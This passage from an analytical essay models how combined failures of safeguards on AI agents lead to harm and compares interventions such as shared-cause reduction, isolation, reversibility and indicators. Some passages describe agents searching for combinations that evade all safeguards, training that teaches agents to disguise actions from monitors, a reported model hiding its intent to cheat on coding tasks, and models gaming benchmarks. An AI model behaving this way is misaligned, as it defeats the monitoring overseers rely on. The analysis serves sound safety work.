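The number of conditions also depends on the system's design. A harmful action at the company normally requires four failures, but only two with the shared log. More independent safeguards would raise the number and more shared causes would lower it, and neither effect can be predicted from a count in web browsers.

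Analysts can also make an interaction look simple by choosing broad terms. "The government lost its experts and its tax base" names two conditions, but each may summarise thousands of decisions by different people. This summary could help explain what happened, but a minister might not be able to tell from it which of those decisions to change.

An AI system that learns adds a further difficulty because it may search for a combination that works. Suppose only one of the 161,700 triples among 100 conditions gets an unauthorised action past every safeguard. Ordinary work might almost never produce that triple, but an agent that tried 1,000 triples a day would find it within 162 days. A thousand such agents that shared results and didn't repeat one another's attempts would find it in under four hours. A combination of only three conditions can therefore be extremely rare in normal use and still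 be unsafe.

It still makes sense to examine pairs and triples early, because 100 factors have only about 167,000 combinations of up to three, compared with about 10³⁰ of any size. But the evidence from software doesn't justify stopping at triples when studying a society, and even a complete list of small combinations would be little help in understanding a decline caused by many small changes adding up.

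### The best single measures can make a poor package

Once analysts have a model, they often rank possible improvements by how much each would reduce the risk. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has published a case study on ranking planned changes to a reactor by their effect on the frequencies of core melts and serious releases. Such a ranking is a sensible guide for choosing a single change, but when several are made, the value of each can depend on the others.

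In the beta-factor model, β is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from causes affecting all the safeguards. The table shows how many unauthorised actions get past the company's safeguards each year.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three safeguards | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Four safeguards | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Reduction from the fourth | 6% | 44% |

A company that considered the fourth safeguard before reducing shared causes (β) would probably reject it. After that reduction, the safeguard is more valuable because it prevents a larger share of the remaining incidents and slightly more incidents per year (0.9 instead of 0.7).

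Other measures make each other less valuable. In the version with the shared log, two harmful actions get through each year. Installing a backup log would prevent one of them, and so would stopping the agent whenever the log is down. Halving the reviewer's failure rate would prevent only half an action a year. A company that ranked the measures by their individual effects might therefore choose the first two, but both deal with the same logging failures, so together they would still leave one harmful action a year. The backup log and the better reviewer together would leave half an action a year.

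The company could avoid this mistake by choosing one measure, recalculating the risk and then choosing the next. After it had installed the backup log, stopping the agent would add nothing, and better review would reduce the risk most. When no measure makes another more valuable, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the risk reduction from the best package of the same size.

Choosing one measure at a time can fail badly when measures depend on each other. For example, an alarm that rings at night is useless if nobody is on duty, and night staff are little use without an alarm, so a company that chose this way would never choose either. It could look for such cases by checking every pair of measures. Twenty measures have 190 pairs, which would take about three hours at a minute each, but the company would still miss any three measures that work only together.

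### Removing shared causes and cutting connections

Some measures reduce the risk from many combinations of failures, so analysts can judge their value without listing every combination. Removing a shared cause is the clearest example. If β is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 prevents over 80% of incidents in a system with three safeguards, whether the shared cause is a log, a supplier or a mistake in training.

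The drawback is that the company has to buy, secure and maintain separate systems, and the replacements may be less reliable. If each of the three safeguards failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, reducing β to 0.01 would leave 9.8 incidents a year, hardly better than the original 10.7. A new shared cause can also replace the old one. For example, three logs on the same cloud service could all disappear in the same outage.

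Separating parts of a system limits how much damage can spread and reduces the number of interactions to analyse. If 100 components can all affect each other, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Splitting them into ten isolated groups of ten leaves 450 pairs and 1,200 triples. AI agents, for example, could be split into teams that can't read one another's files or send one another instructions.

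But connections can also limit the damage from a failure. A pipe between two villages lets one well supply both if the other runs dry, though it can also carry contamination between them. Closing the pipe makes sense only if contamination is the greater danger. Isolation also fails when people create workarounds or overlook a connection, such as the internal service that OpenAI's agents shared in the Hugging Face incident.

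**Slower connections.** Adding a delay to a connection keeps most of its benefit and gives people time to intervene. For example, the company could hold every large transfer of customer records for an hour. That helps only if somebody can respond within the hour, and OpenAI's staff took much longer than that to begin stopping the tests. Delays can also cause harm when an agent needs to act quickly, such as to install an urgent security update.

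### Keeping the ability to reverse

Being able to go back to the previous way of working is useful whatever combination of causes led to the problem. Suppose that once in five years the government's AI system adopts a harmful benefits rule, which costs €10 million a month until somebody withdraws it. If the ministry can return to manual decisions in three months, each rule costs €30 million, or an average of €6 million a year. If it needs three years, the average is €72 million a year. Keeping enough trained staff to return in three months instead of three years would therefore save an average of €66 million a year, far more than the expense if the staff cost €20 million a year.

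If such rules appeared only once in 50 years, the saving would be €6.6 million a year, less than the cost of the staff. The government might still want to keep the staff if the harm could be far larger than it expects. Analysts should then say that it is spending money to protect against its own uncertainty, instead of presenting reversibility as free.

Reversal doesn't help with harm that is immediate and permanent. The company can switch off an agent that has published customer records, but it can't undo the disclosure. A fallback also loses value if nobody practises using it or nobody notices the harm. It may also encourage risky decisions, because managers who believe they can always go back may check a new system less carefully before adopting it.

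### Indicators and feedback loops

Touzet and colleagues call for risk models that analysts keep updating with indicators of risk and of how well safeguards work. An indicator can warn of a combination of failures that nobody listed, as long as the combination changes something people measure. For example, a rise in the number of tasks that the benefits ministry can't complete without AI would matter whether the cause was staff cuts, new software or more complicated rules.

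Watching more indicators produces more false alarms. If each of 20 indicators independently gives a false alarm in 5% of months, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 64%. Acting only when at least two indicators give an alarm in the same month would reduce this to 26%, but would miss a danger that affects only one. Indicators also stop being useful when people or AI systems learn to produce good scores. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised this concern about AI benchmarks. They were also concerned that models may recognise that they are being tested, and that a test can no longer distinguish between models when most of them score near the maximum.

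**Leverage points.** Changing how a system responds to its own behaviour may help more than adjusting it repeatedly. In *Leverage Points* (1999), the systems researcher Donella Meadows ranked 12 kinds of places to intervene in a system by how effective she thought they were. Numbers such as taxes and standards came last. Above them were delays and the strength of feedback loops, then who receives information, then rules and goals, and at the top people's deepest assumptions. To show the effect of information, she described identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall. Families who could see the meter used about 30% less electricity at the same price. She told this as an anecdote, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be.

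The feedback model of the government shows why the distinction can matter. If pushback weakens, slowing the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.3 would only delay 85% reliance on AI from year 20 to about year 40. Keeping the strength of pushback constant, perhaps by giving citizens a legal right to a human decision, would make reliance level off at 50%.

The model also shows an exception to Meadows's ranking. Reducing the same growth rate below 0.2 would make reliance fall, which is a better result than changing the feedback. Meadows recognised that changing a number can have a large effect when it pushes a system into a different pattern. She based her ranking on experience rather than a test, and called it tentative. It is more useful for finding possible intervention points than for deciding which to try first.

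Interventions high on the list also tend to meet more resistance, because they threaten what powerful people want from the system. Feedback can go wrong even when everybody supports it. Suppose the company plants 20 actions each month and sets the reviewer's hours by the share the reviewer catches. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% would, by chance, catch 80% or fewer in about one month in eight. Managers who responded every time would keep changing the hours for no reason. They could plant more actions or average several months, but then they would take longer to notice a real decline.

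### Measures that rank well in several models

Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing interventions across several models, because models that give different estimates of the total damage can still show the same intervention to be best. They argue that this agreement may matter more for a decision than an accurate total. The four versions of the company example can test this idea on three possible measures: training that halves the number of unauthorised actions, a fourth safeguard of the same kind, and better instructions that halve the reviewer's own failures.

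| How the safeguards fail | Harmful actions a year | Reduction from training | Reduction from a fourth safeguard | Reduction from a better reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 1.0 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| With a shared log | 2.0 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| With β = 0.1 | 10.7 | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| More often on disguised actions | 5.5 | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The totals differ by a factor of more than ten, but the fourth safeguard beats the better reviewer in every row. If the two cost the same, the company can choose between them without knowing which model is right. Training is better than the fourth safeguard in two of the models and worse in the other two, so it would be worth spending some money to find out how the safeguards fail together before choosing between the two.

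Which option looks better depends on what the company averages. The average percentage reduction is 53% for the fourth safeguard and 50% for training. But if the company considers all four models equally likely and averages the number of harmful actions, training leaves 2.4 a year and the fourth safeguard leaves 3.2. The second calculation is better for reducing expected harm because it gives more weight to the models in which more harm happens.

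Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers weight each model by how accurate its past predictions were. Forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day, but analysts of an AI catastrophe have no such record, so their weights would rest largely on judgement. Building several models also takes experts and money that the field already lacks. Agreement among the models is weak evidence if they all omit the same thing, much as several safeguards give little protection if they share a weakness.

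### When a measure changes behaviour

All four models assume that training removes disguised and plain actions in equal proportion. An agent might instead learn to hide what it is doing. Suppose that training halves the number of unauthorised actions from 1,000 to 500 a year, but all 500 are now disguised. Each safeguard misses 30% of disguised actions, so the number that get past all three is:

500 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 13.5 a year

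That is more than twice the original 5.5, although the agent misbehaves only half as often. The company would be worse off if more than about 202 of the remaining 500 actions were disguised. The company might also overestimate how well the training had worked, because the monitor would stop 350 actions a year instead of 900.

OpenAI researchers reported a real case of this kind in 2025. When they penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it often continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention. This experiment doesn't show how often ordinary safety training has this effect, but it does show that relying on the assumption in the table without testing it is unsafe.

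People adapt to new measures too. If the company punishes reviewers for every harmful action they approve, they may block anything unfamiliar. Other staff may then send urgent work through personal accounts that no monitor covers. The reviewers' failure rate would fall, but more of the company's work would escape review.

A small trial can reveal some of these effects before a measure becomes hard to withdraw. The company could train one group of agents, leave a similar group unchanged and have investigators classify every unauthorised action they find in each. If the share of disguised actions rose only in the trained group, the company would have a reason to improve its monitoring before extending the training. The trial would miss disguised actions that neither the safeguards nor the investigators detected, and it might be too short to show how agents and staff adapt over several years.
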